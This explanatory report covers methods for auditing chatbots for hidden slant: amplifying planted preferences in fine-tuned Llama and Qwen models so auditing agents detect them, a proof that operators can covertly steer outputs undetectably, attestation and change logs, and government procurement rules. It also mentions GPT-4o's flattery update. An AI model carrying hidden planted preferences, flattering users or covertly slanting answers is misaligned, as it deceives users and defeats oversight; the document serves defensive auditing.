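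1. The auditor collects prompts that have nothing to do with any particular bias. The researchers used 5,000 everyday instructions.
2. The auditor leaves the base model's weights unchanged and attaches a "cartridge" to it. This is a small set of adjustable numbers that affects the model much as a hidden prompt would. The best cartridge was equivalent to a prompt of only 16 tokens.
3. The auditor trains the cartridge until the base model with the cartridge predicts next tokens as nearly as possible like the suspect model.
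4. An auditing agent questions the base model with the cartridge and reports any preference that keeps appearing.

The training in the third step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ_v p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

For each token v, p(v) is the suspect model's probability and q(v) is that of the base model with the cartridge. D is zero if p and q match exactly.

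The method works because the cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the two models. It captures the strongest consistent difference and leaves out many of the scattered ones. For example, a planted preference might add 1 to the score of the token "owl" on every prompt, while other effects of the training subtract 0.9 on prompts that have nothing to do with animals. On those prompts, the net change of 0.1 multiplies the odds of "owl" by only about 1.1, too little to notice. A cartridge that kept the planted preference and left out the other effects would multiply the odds by about 2.7.

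The researchers found evidence of this pattern in a model with a planted preference for owls. When they broke the difference between the suspect and base models into components, the eight largest contained 86 percent of the change in owl-related tokens but only 51 percent of the total change. The owl preference also varied with cartridge size, as their theory predicted. It was strongest with 16 tokens and weaker with smaller or larger cartridges.

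They tested the method on versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, that preferred either owls or the soft drink Fanta. They chose versions that revealed the preference when asked about animals or drinks but not when asked unrelated questions. Two auditing agents, Petri and the AuditBench investigator, each had 30 sessions with every version. The table shows how often the agents named the right preference.

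| Preference | Agent | Suspect model | With the cartridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench investigator | 17% | 67% |

Larger add-ons and full copies of the suspect model also learned the preference, but they learned to keep it out of unrelated answers, so Petri's success rate with them never exceeded 47 percent in the main tests. The cartridge still worked after the researchers trained the owl model further on mathematics, and Petri succeeded in 28 of 30 sessions. On a second model, Qwen3-4B, the cartridge raised Petri's success rate from 12 to 40 percent for owls and from 8 to 47 percent for Fanta.

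These are large improvements, but the auditing agents had a considerable advantage because Petri's instructions stated that the model had a planted preference, which a real auditor would not know. Talaei and colleagues report no trials on unmodified models, so the method's false alarm rate is unknown, and the base-rate calculation can't be done without it. In about a quarter of sessions, the agents reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. Before amplification, Petri had found the real preferences in only about a third of sessions. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had trouble telling the real finding from the spurious one.

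The choice of biases also helped, because a liking for owls or Fanta shows up as one word, while a political slant can affect an answer's arguments, examples and emphasis without favouring any particular word. The researchers expect political framing to be harder and leave it for later work. They also planted every preference by training the model to behave as though it had a hidden prompt, behaviour that a cartridge is well suited to reproducing. Preferences that enter a model in other ways may be harder to amplify.

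Because the method looks for differences from the base model, it cannot find a bias that the base model already has. The access it needs also limits who can use it. A company that has paid a contractor to adapt an open model such as Llama has both models and could run the test before deploying the adapted one. A journalist who suspects ChatGPT of favouring a company has neither the base model nor the full probabilities, and must guess which questions to ask.

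## Finding where a change was made and checking it against what was declared

A test can show that a chatbot's answers have moved towards one party or company without showing which part of the system caused it. The developer may have retrained the model, an employee may have edited the hidden instructions, or the retrieval step may have started to fetch different pages. Attribution means establishing which part was responsible and who decided on the change. An outsider can rarely establish either from the answers alone, and so needs more access to the system or a public commitment to compare the answers with.

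### Why answers do not reveal their source

Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem and proves that answers alone cannot solve it in general. Suppose a model gives each possible next word w the probability P(w), and its operator wants users to get a different set of probabilities, Q(w). Before the software draws a word, the operator adds this amount to each word's score:

s(w) = log[Q(w) / P(w)]

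Adding s(w) to a word's score multiplies its probability, P(w), by Q(w) / P(w), which gives Q(w). The final rescaling, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, has no effect because the values of Q already add up to 1. The system therefore draws words with exactly the probabilities Q. A second model that had learned Q in training and ran without adjustment would do the same.

For example, suppose that a sentence about a new regulation can continue only with "protects" or "burdens":

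| | "protects" | "burdens" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Amount added to model A's score | +0.223 | −0.470 |
| Model A after the adjustment | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Model B, with no adjustment | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An auditor who collected a million answers from each system could estimate the 0.75 very precisely but still could not tell the adjusted model A from model B. The proof's only condition is that model A must give some probability to every word that model B might use. Models nearly always meet this condition because the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities never produces a zero.

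The proof covers one point in one text. To imitate model B everywhere, the operator would need the right adjustment for every possible context. The obvious way to calculate it is to run model B as well, which few operators would bother to do. But a political slant does not require an exact copy, and an auditor with a limited number of answers could not distinguish a close imitation from model B. Camargo extends the conclusion, less formally, to hidden instructions, retrieval and changes to a model's internal activations. The paper is conceptual; it shows that hidden steering is feasible and reports no misconduct by any provider.

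Outsiders can still narrow down where a change was made by comparing deployments that differ in a known way. The *New York Times* compared the public and business versions of Grok, and the result suggested that the change was in the public bot's instructions. An auditor should also record the date, product and account type with every finding, because the same model can behave differently when any of these changes.

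### What further access adds

| Access | What the auditor can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Measure a shift directly | Different layers can produce the same probabilities |
| Published weights | Run the model without the operator's additions | The operator may be using other weights |
| Hidden instructions | Remove lines and see whether the slant disappears | The operator may supply a different text from the one in use |
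| Logs | Match the date of a shift to a particular change | The operator may omit or alter entries |
| Staff interviews | Ask who decided on a change and why | People may forget, guess or mislead |

With text alone, an auditor would need about 150 answers from each system to detect the change from 0.60 to 0.75 reliably. If the service reports token probabilities, the auditor can read off the change. One summary that Camargo suggests is the total variation distance:

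δ = ½ × Σ_w |P_served(w) − P_reference(w)|

In the example, δ is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. This is the largest difference between the two systems' probabilities for any set of words.

Token probabilities can sometimes help show where a change was made, too. If the service reports probabilities from before the adjustment, the reported figure for "protects" will be 0.60, but model A will use the word 75 percent of the time. If it reports probabilities from after the adjustment, the auditor can compare how the odds change across prompts. In the example, the adjustment doubles the odds of "protects" from 1.5 to 3. Software that added the same amounts everywhere would double those odds on every prompt, whereas retraining would usually change them by different amounts in different contexts. A careful operator could hide this pattern by varying the adjustment.

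Published weights let the auditor test the model apart from the service. If a clean copy has the same slant as the service, the weights are enough to explain it, and the auditor can examine the training next. If it doesn't, the slant probably comes from something around the model, as most of the evasiveness in DeepSeek's official service seems to.

Testers with access to the hidden instructions can run experiments like xAI's ablations. Removing one line at a time may not be enough, because two lines might each produce the slant on their own. With three suspect lines, there are only eight combinations to test.

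Logs narrow the search to changes made around the time the model's behavior changed. Suppose an auditor's saved answers show a shift between Monday and Tuesday. If the log lists only one change in that period, an edit to the instructions, that edit is the likely cause. If it lists five changes, someone has to replay them one by one.

Interviews are most useful for learning what files can't show, such as whether a manager knew what an edit would do. They also matter when training caused the change. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), developers' written policies often contain contradictions and gaps, which leave considerable discretion to the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers. A developer could give its raters new guidance on immigration without changing its public policy or system prompt, and an auditor would have to know to ask for that guidance.

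### How attestation works

Most of the weaknesses in the table arise because the auditor has to trust what the operator supplies. Attestation reduces the need for that trust by giving cryptographic evidence of what is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's own operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists versions from Intel, AMD and Arm. A check has four steps:

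1. The system computes a hash of each component. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. The auditor sends a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the nonce with a key built into the hardware. The processor's manufacturer vouches for that key.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

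Camargo writes the signed report as

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

where K is the signing key and H is the hash function. The components are the weights θ, the rules for adjusting the output I, the sampling settings S and the serving code C, and t is the time. He also proposes a fuller list that would include hashes of the hidden instructions, the retrieval set-up and any changes to internal activations.

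A hash of the weights alone would not reveal an edit to the system prompt. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once, at startup, and then ties each output to the model, the input and the system prompt that produced it. Someone who received a suspicious answer could then prove which system prompt produced it.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system whose developers put the expected hashes of the model's files inside the attested software. At startup, a loader checks the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) against those hashes, and the model starts only if they match. The attested software also checks the graphics processors, so users rely on the service for that step instead of examining the evidence themselves.

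The auditor also has to know that the attested machine is the one answering. Otherwise an operator could show auditors a valid report from one machine and serve the public from another. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to include the encryption key for the connection in the signed report. Anyone who connects with that key is then talking to the attested machine.

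Attestation is a very sensitive test for changes in the layers it covers. Unlike a model's answers, hashes do not vary by chance, so a new hash always means that somebody changed something. However, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that any change in configuration produces a different report. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt and adding an instruction to favour a political party would both produce a new hash, so the auditor has to read the text to find out which happened. An operator that wants to keep its instructions confidential can show them only to the auditor, who can hash the text and check that the result matches the signed report.

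### What a log of changes adds

A report describes the system at one moment, so an operator could pass a check, run different instructions, and restore the approved ones before the next check. Camargo therefore proposes a log in which the operator signs and records every policy change.

An operator can make such a log tamper-evident by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. If the operator later deleted or rewrote an entry, the hashes after it would no longer match, and anyone who had kept a recent hash could prove the change. The log is complete only if the serving software blocks any unlogged configuration from running.

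For the version of Grok that ran for 16 hours in July 2025, such a log would have recorded when it started, when it stopped and which instructions it used. If xAI had also deposited their text with an auditor, someone could have rebuilt that version and tested it.

### What providers offer, and what attestation cannot settle

Users of the leading chatbots cannot yet make these checks. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed the field in September, reports that Google and Amazon sell the underlying protection to cloud customers but do not offer it in Vertex AI and Bedrock, the services through which they provide language models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a feature. *Beyond Training* rates attested inference as a near-term option and estimates that providers could adapt existing hardware if a regulator required it within two to three years. So the main obstacle seems to be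 the lack of any requirement or commercial reason to offer it.

Even perfect attestation would prove only what ran. If an operator attested a configuration that included an instruction to favour one party, every check would succeed. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* puts it, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A program's hash is useful only if somebody has examined the source code and can build exactly the same program from it. Someone must also judge whether the declared policy is acceptable, which brings back the dispute over neutrality.

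Attestation also has technical limits. Ordinary attestation certifies which software is installed, but guaranteeing what the device computes afterwards requires a further proof of execution, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026). *Referential Security* warns that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. An auditor should therefore be wary if the company that runs the chatbot also controls the keys and the service that checks the signatures.

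Retrieval is harder to attest. An operator can attest its search software, but not the web pages the software will fetch, which may not exist yet. When Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering, a hash of its search software would have been the same whatever Musk had posted.

### Declared policy as a reference

An auditor can avoid much of the dispute over neutrality by comparing a system with what its developer has declared. A slant then counts as hidden if it departs from the declaration, whether or not anyone considers the declaration fair. A chatbot whose developer declares a conservative viewpoint would pass if it gave conservative answers, and fail if it became liberal without the developer disclosing the change.

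OpenAI's Model Spec is the most detailed declaration of this kind. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

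An earlier version, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), shows how specific such rules can be. When asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should normally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. When asked whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly state that slavery is wrong. An auditor could ask the euthanasia question 200 times and count the answers that take a stance. An answer that takes either side breaks the rule, so the auditor doesn't have to locate the centre of the debate.

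However, the same version also requires the model to give each viewpoint attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance differs between countries, so an auditor would again have to choose which country's public to use.

In its "red-line principles", OpenAI also commits to being transparent when it significantly adapts ChatGPT's behaviour, for example through system messages or because of local laws. The October revision left these principles unchanged, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a stronger commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A secret instruction to favour a candidate would break that commitment. An outsider cannot see the system messages, but an auditor with an attested copy could read them to check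 for such an instruction.

These commitments cover OpenAI's own consumer products. Businesses that build on its models may change the default viewpoint. In one of the Spec's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's policy allows such an instruction, but adding it to an existing product without telling users would still be a hidden modification. An auditor therefore needs declarations from both the product's operator and the model's developer.

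In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a member of OpenAI's alignment team, writing in a personal capacity, contrasts the Model Spec's rules, each with its own level of authority, with Anthropic's constitution, which describes what makes Claude what it is. Mowshowitz similarly says the constitution emphasises character and virtue. A description of character may guide a model well in unforeseen situations, but an auditor will find it harder to identify a breach than with rules.

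Published system prompts are much easier to check because they are exact texts. An auditor could give Anthropic's published prompt to the same Claude model through the API and use a change test to compare its answers with the app's. A difference would mean that something outside the published prompt affects the app's answers. The cause might be harmless, such as the descriptions of the app's tools, which Anthropic does not publish. Publication also does not guarantee that the text is the one in use, as xAI's hand-copied prompts showed.

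### When a model departs from its policy

A departure from declared policy does not prove that anyone secretly changed the system. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, cannot cover every situation and may generalise in unexpected ways. In April 2025, for instance, an update made GPT-4o more inclined to flatter users, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals in training, which users could not have worked out from the flattery alone.

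To separate old shortcomings from new changes, the auditor can combine the declared policy with a change test:

| | Policy unchanged | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers unchanged | Any departure is an old one | The model may not have caught up |
| Answers changed | Undisclosed change, deliberate or accidental | Disclosed change, if the new policy describes it |

The auditor needs dated copies of both the model's answers and the policy. The most suspicious case is a model that stops following a rule that has not changed, because a delay in training cannot explain the change in behavior.

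Two studies in 2025 measured how closely models follow such documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 20 prompts for each statement in three developers' policies. In the main comparison, each developer's model both answered the prompts and judged the answers. Anthropic's models followed the company's 2023 constitution in about 82 percent of answers, OpenAI's followed the Model Spec in 76 percent, and Google's followed the rules for an earlier research chatbot, Sparrow, in 64 percent. Using judges from all three companies made little difference.

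The researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so these percentages do not describe everyday use. They also shouldn't be used to rank the companies, because some companies' policies are harder to follow than others. GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well on presenting varied political opinions. With only 20 prompts per statement, though, a score near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points.

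Badly worded rules caused some of the failures. Under the Model Spec, a model had to try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice without details. Judges therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR might save a person's life.

### How much a vague policy permits

One objection to using declared policy is that a developer can write one so vague that it permits almost anything. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a model to choose between two values, then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The judges decided by majority vote, with ambiguous answers counted as failures. At least one of the five models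 failed on 23.9 percent of 1,000 randomly drawn requests, and on 82.1 percent of requests where the models disagreed strongly.

So the Model Spec does rule out a good deal, at least on difficult requests, but the judges often disagreed about what. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 percent, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed on about 72 percent of answers on average, but the judges' agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for example, about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 passed the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

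Objectivity was one of the ambiguous terms. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model emphasised social equity and another emphasised the market. Zhang and colleagues thought both answers were reasonable but broke the rule on objectivity, and concluded that a truly neutral answer might not exist. In other cases, very different answers all passed. An operator could therefore move a model from one permitted framing to another without any compliance test detecting the change.

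The objection is weaker against a finding that a change was undisclosed. Suppose a policy allows a model to emphasise either the benefits or the costs of regulation, and the operator secretly switches it from one to the other. The policy is vague enough that the operator has not broken it, but users could not have learned of the switch from it. A change test can detect the switch, and the auditor can then check whether any announcement mentioned it.

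Developers could also make their policies more precise by publishing tests for them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) released a set of OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and the company reports broad improvement over time. Outsiders would also want evidence of how the developer trains and checks its models. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls this process evidence, to distinguish it from behavioural evidence, which comes from the models' answers, and finds significant gaps in what is available. Examples in the policy help only if they settle hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October revision have obvious answers. Such examples would not tell an auditor what the Spec requires on a question like regional pricing.

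## What governments have required and tested

An auditor who compares a chatbot with its developer's declared policy depends on what the developer chooses to publish. A government that buys chatbots can make further disclosure and testing conditions of the sale. Since July 2025, the United States has required the language models its agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, but the main documents do not explain how to measure neutrality. China prescribes both the values a model must uphold and the share of test questions it must pass. The European Union regulates some kinds of political manipulation but has no general rule on slant.

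### The two principles in the US order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

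The neutrality principle also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. This comes close to banning hidden modifications, but it covers only intentional ones, and outsiders can rarely establish intent. A developer does not break the rule if its model leans left because of the training text.

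The developer rule's exception for judgements that users can find out about is also hard to reconcile with the demand for nonpartisan tools. The exception might allow Gab's openly conservative model Arya, for example, but the demand seems to exclude it.

The order's only example of a dogma is one the administration opposes. Suppose a federal employee asks a model how an agency should recruit engineers, and the model gives the arguments for and against diversity targets. That is a good answer under a rule that rewards covering both sides, but an official who took the order's example literally could object to the arguments for diversity targets.

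### What vendors have to hand over

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. On 11 December 2025, its director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Agencies were to add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. By 11 March 2026, they had to give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI.

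Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; and a channel for complaints. Developers use the cards to summarize how they trained a model, what risks they found and how it scored on tests. A card may or may not include a test of political slant.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that this may apply to systems open to the public. The optional list includes much of what an outside auditor lacks, such as system prompts, the kinds of answer that filters block, and any instructions or fine-tuning that a reseller has added. It also includes the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using paired political prompts. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can.

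One optional item covers changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Answers to it would reveal an instruction added for the Chinese government and, on a literal reading, one added for the state of California. No item covers changes made to satisfy the US federal government.

The memo does not specify a required test, score or threshold. One vendor might therefore tell an agency that its model treats 95 percent of prompt pairs equally, while another reports an average bias score of 0.1. These figures use different definitions of neutrality, so the agency couldn't tell which model was less slanted. Each vendor would also have chosen the questions and quite possibly used its own model as the judge.

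A vendor can also report only its best results. Suppose a model treats 90 percent of pairs equally, and its developer tests it ten times with 100 independent pairs each time. By chance, the scores will typically differ from 90 by about 3 points, and the highest will be nearly 95 on average. The memo calls for the vendor's results and methods but does not require the vendor to announce its tests in advance, though doing so would stop it from reporting only the best run.

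Enforcement is fairly lenient. Agencies should make the requirements material to payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure. The memo does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies use to buy commercial products, has turned the principles into contract terms. The wording has changed a good deal in the process.

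The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was published in March. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems were truthful and neutral, and it restored DEI as the example of a dogma. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares this draft with a second one from June. The June draft removed both the reference to DEI and the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to ensure neutrality, not just make efforts to. It also listed the ways someone might introduce ideological content: the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval, system prompts and other configuration choices. That list covers most of the layers at which slant can enter a deployed system.

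The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles". Contractors now must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively.

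| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Commercial efforts to ensure truthful, neutral answers | Ensure truthful, neutral answers | Reasonable efforts at accurate, objective answers |
| Ban on partisan judgements | Yes, with DEI as the example of a dogma | Yes, with no example | No |
| When the government can suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
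| Contractor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set for each contract | Up to 25 percent of the affected order |

The final clause still lets the government run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Contractors must also supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

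The final wording drops the contractual ban on partisan judgements, which lightens the contractor's duty, but it also broadens the government's power to suspend. Under the earlier drafts, a suspension lasted until the contractor had dealt with a performance problem. The final wording does not tie suspension to any problem. A vendor can still lose the government's business over a test with no announced pass mark.

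The clause also exempts fully open models from its rules on foreign control. These are models whose developers release the architecture, weights, code and training data. Open-weight models are not exempt. This distinction is sensible for detecting slant, because a buyer can use the weights to test a model but not to see what data it was trained on.

### Notice of changes that increase bias

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that "materially increases" bias in a model's answers, weakens its safety limits, or makes it less truthful or capable. All three versions include a similar duty. This part of the US rules addresses hidden modifications most directly, since a contractor could otherwise change a model's politics without telling the agency that uses it.

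Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. The notice is therefore not an advance warning. Suppose a contractor rewrites a system prompt on 1 March and runs its monthly bias test on 31 March. It could report the result on 7 April and still be on time, after 37 days of altered answers. The version of Grok that praised Hitler ran for 16 hours, so a notice about a similar failure could arrive long after the contractor had fixed it.

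A contractor that never tests for bias may never identify an increase. The duty to report could discourage testing, because testing may reveal problems that the contractor must then report. An agency can reduce this risk by running its own tests.

The word "increases" is also a problem, because an agency can't establish that bias has increased without a neutral point. If an update moves a model from 5 points left of centre to 5 points right, the model has shifted by 10 points but its bias has not increased, so the contractor could argue that it had nothing to report. A duty to report any material shift in political answers would cover this change without requiring agreement on the centre.

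When a contractor does give notice, it must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. The notice goes to the government, so members of the public who use the same model won't see it unless somebody publishes it.

### Testing the system that officials use

The final clause gives the government better access than most outside auditors have. According to Zava, officials can run their own automated benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for them, and the contractor must use its best efforts to provide the tools. The tests therefore cover the contractor's hidden instructions and filters as well as the model.

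The clause also helps preserve a reference for change tests. Before replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government simultaneous access to the old and new versions for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent on one topic takes about 1,560 answers from each version, or 52 a day for 30 days. An agency could easily collect that many answers on each of dozens of topics.

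This right applies only when a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, so editing an existing model's system prompt would not trigger it. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to get access to the successor.

Contractors must also provide a summary of the steps their systems took, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved, as far as the systems record them. This could help an agency find out whether a slant came from the retrieved pages. According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

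Under the March draft, the government owned its benchmarks and did not have to disclose them to contractors. The June draft let the government keep them secret in advance but required it to reveal them if it cited biased answers as the basis for action against a contractor. Neither Will nor Zava mentions whether the final clause kept this requirement.

Keeping questions secret before a test makes sense, because it stops a contractor from preparing for them. Secrecy is much harder to justify after the test, because a contractor accused of bias needs to know whether the questions were loaded, whether the scorer made mistakes and how often the same test flags an unchanged model.

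The June arrangement was a reasonable compromise. The government could improve it by publishing a hash of its questions and scoring rules before each test, then revealing the text if it acted on the result. The contractor could then check that officials had not rewritten the test after seeing the answers. After revealing the text, the government would have to write new questions for the next test.

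### CAISI's agreement with GSA and the Pentagon's templates

GSA could get technical help from CAISI, the federal centre that tested Chinese models for state narratives. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the two announced a joint initiative on 18 March 2026 to improve how the government evaluates AI models and services for procurement. That could include tests for ideological content, but it does not commit CAISI to writing them.

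The OMB memo does not assign that job to anyone either. It sets out what agencies must ask of vendors and expressly excludes the development of general methods and standards for measuring AI. The principles therefore took effect before anyone had agreed on a measurement, and the memo sets no deadline for producing one.

CAISI could not reuse its test unchanged on American products, because a domestic version would need a list of American talking points that count as ideological. If the list included only positions associated with one party, a model could score perfectly by adopting the other party's positions. A list with positions from both parties would be fairer, but someone would still have to choose them and decide which are opinions and which are facts.

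The Pentagon has instead standardised the paperwork for applying the two principles. On 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, its principal director for contracting policy, sent buyers three templates. One helps officials choose which documents to demand, another lists what bidders must submit, and the third provides contract wording. Tenaglia said compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to the product and its risks, Harper reports.

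The Pentagon's templates, which give its buyers standard language to enforce "unbiased AI principles", appeared a day after GSA's final clause took effect. By then GSA had dropped most references to those principles. A company that sells the same model to both may therefore promise the Pentagon neutrality but promise GSA only reasonable efforts at accuracy.

### China's prescribed values and pass rates

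Unlike the American rules, China's include numerical thresholds. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

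*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets out a test for these duties. Under it, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of core socialist values. It also builds two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The provider then draws samples and compares the results with fixed limits. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

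| Questions | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| General test bank | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95 percent refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5 percent refusals |

The main test gives quite a precise measurement. With 1,000 independent questions, a model that gives acceptable answers 92 percent of the time would pass about 99 times in 100, while one that does so 88 percent of the time would pass about 3 times in 100. But providers may assess themselves, which gives them some of the same freedom to choose questions that American vendors have.

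The test can have a pass rate because the state has already decided which answers are acceptable. It rewards conformity with official values, so it cannot serve as a test for slant. If an operator secretly made a model more favourable to the Communist Party, its score might well rise, while a change that made it discuss the party's mistakes more openly could cause it to fail.

The standard also limits refusals, and the questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national image. A provider therefore can't comply by making its model refuse every sensitive question, and has to train it to give acceptable answers to at least some political ones. This may help explain the party narratives that CAISI found in DeepSeek's downloaded weights, although the standard does not prove how DeepSeek trained them.

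### European law and state-backed tests

The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act both touch on political influence, but neither requires a chatbot to be neutral.

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A slightly favourable account of one party's tax plan would probably be far below that threshold. The act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. This category would cover a tool built to persuade voters, but a general chatbot has many other purposes, and an operator who secretly slanted one would be unlikely to declare that intention.

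Another provision requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but not to disclose that the system's political answers have changed. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks to society, which could include large-scale manipulation. Regulators could use this requirement to ask about slant, although it does not define slant.

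The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to public debate and elections, take steps to reduce them, and undergo an independent audit every year. Researchers approved by a regulator can also ask these companies for data. These powers could help an auditor find out how Grok's replies on X had changed before an election. The rules apply to a standalone chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine, and they address risks to society as a whole, so a small bias for or against one company might not qualify.

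Estonia and Sweden have backed tests of Chinese models. The tests provide evidence but impose no duties on developers. Sweden's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers had trouble removing built-in guidance, so a ministry building its own assistant on a Chinese model would need to test the finished product as well as the original. A European government can learn little from tests of Chinese models about slants in the American models it might buy instead.

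### The case for government terms, and the objections

A government, like any large customer, can set conditions for what it buys. It has particular reason to do so because its employees may use a chatbot to summarise public comments or draft advice to ministers, and a slant could affect those documents unnoticed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* says GSA is right to seek secure procurement. A government can also obtain access that developers rarely give to journalists, and private buyers can copy its terms, as Zava recommends for the evaluation period.

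Suppliers object that they cannot make promises about models they do not control. A firm that sells the government a dashboard may use another developer's model, which that developer can change without asking. In a comment quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, said that contractors in this position cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir made the same objection and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected instead that the June draft would place duties on publishers of open models who have no contract with the government and never see its data.

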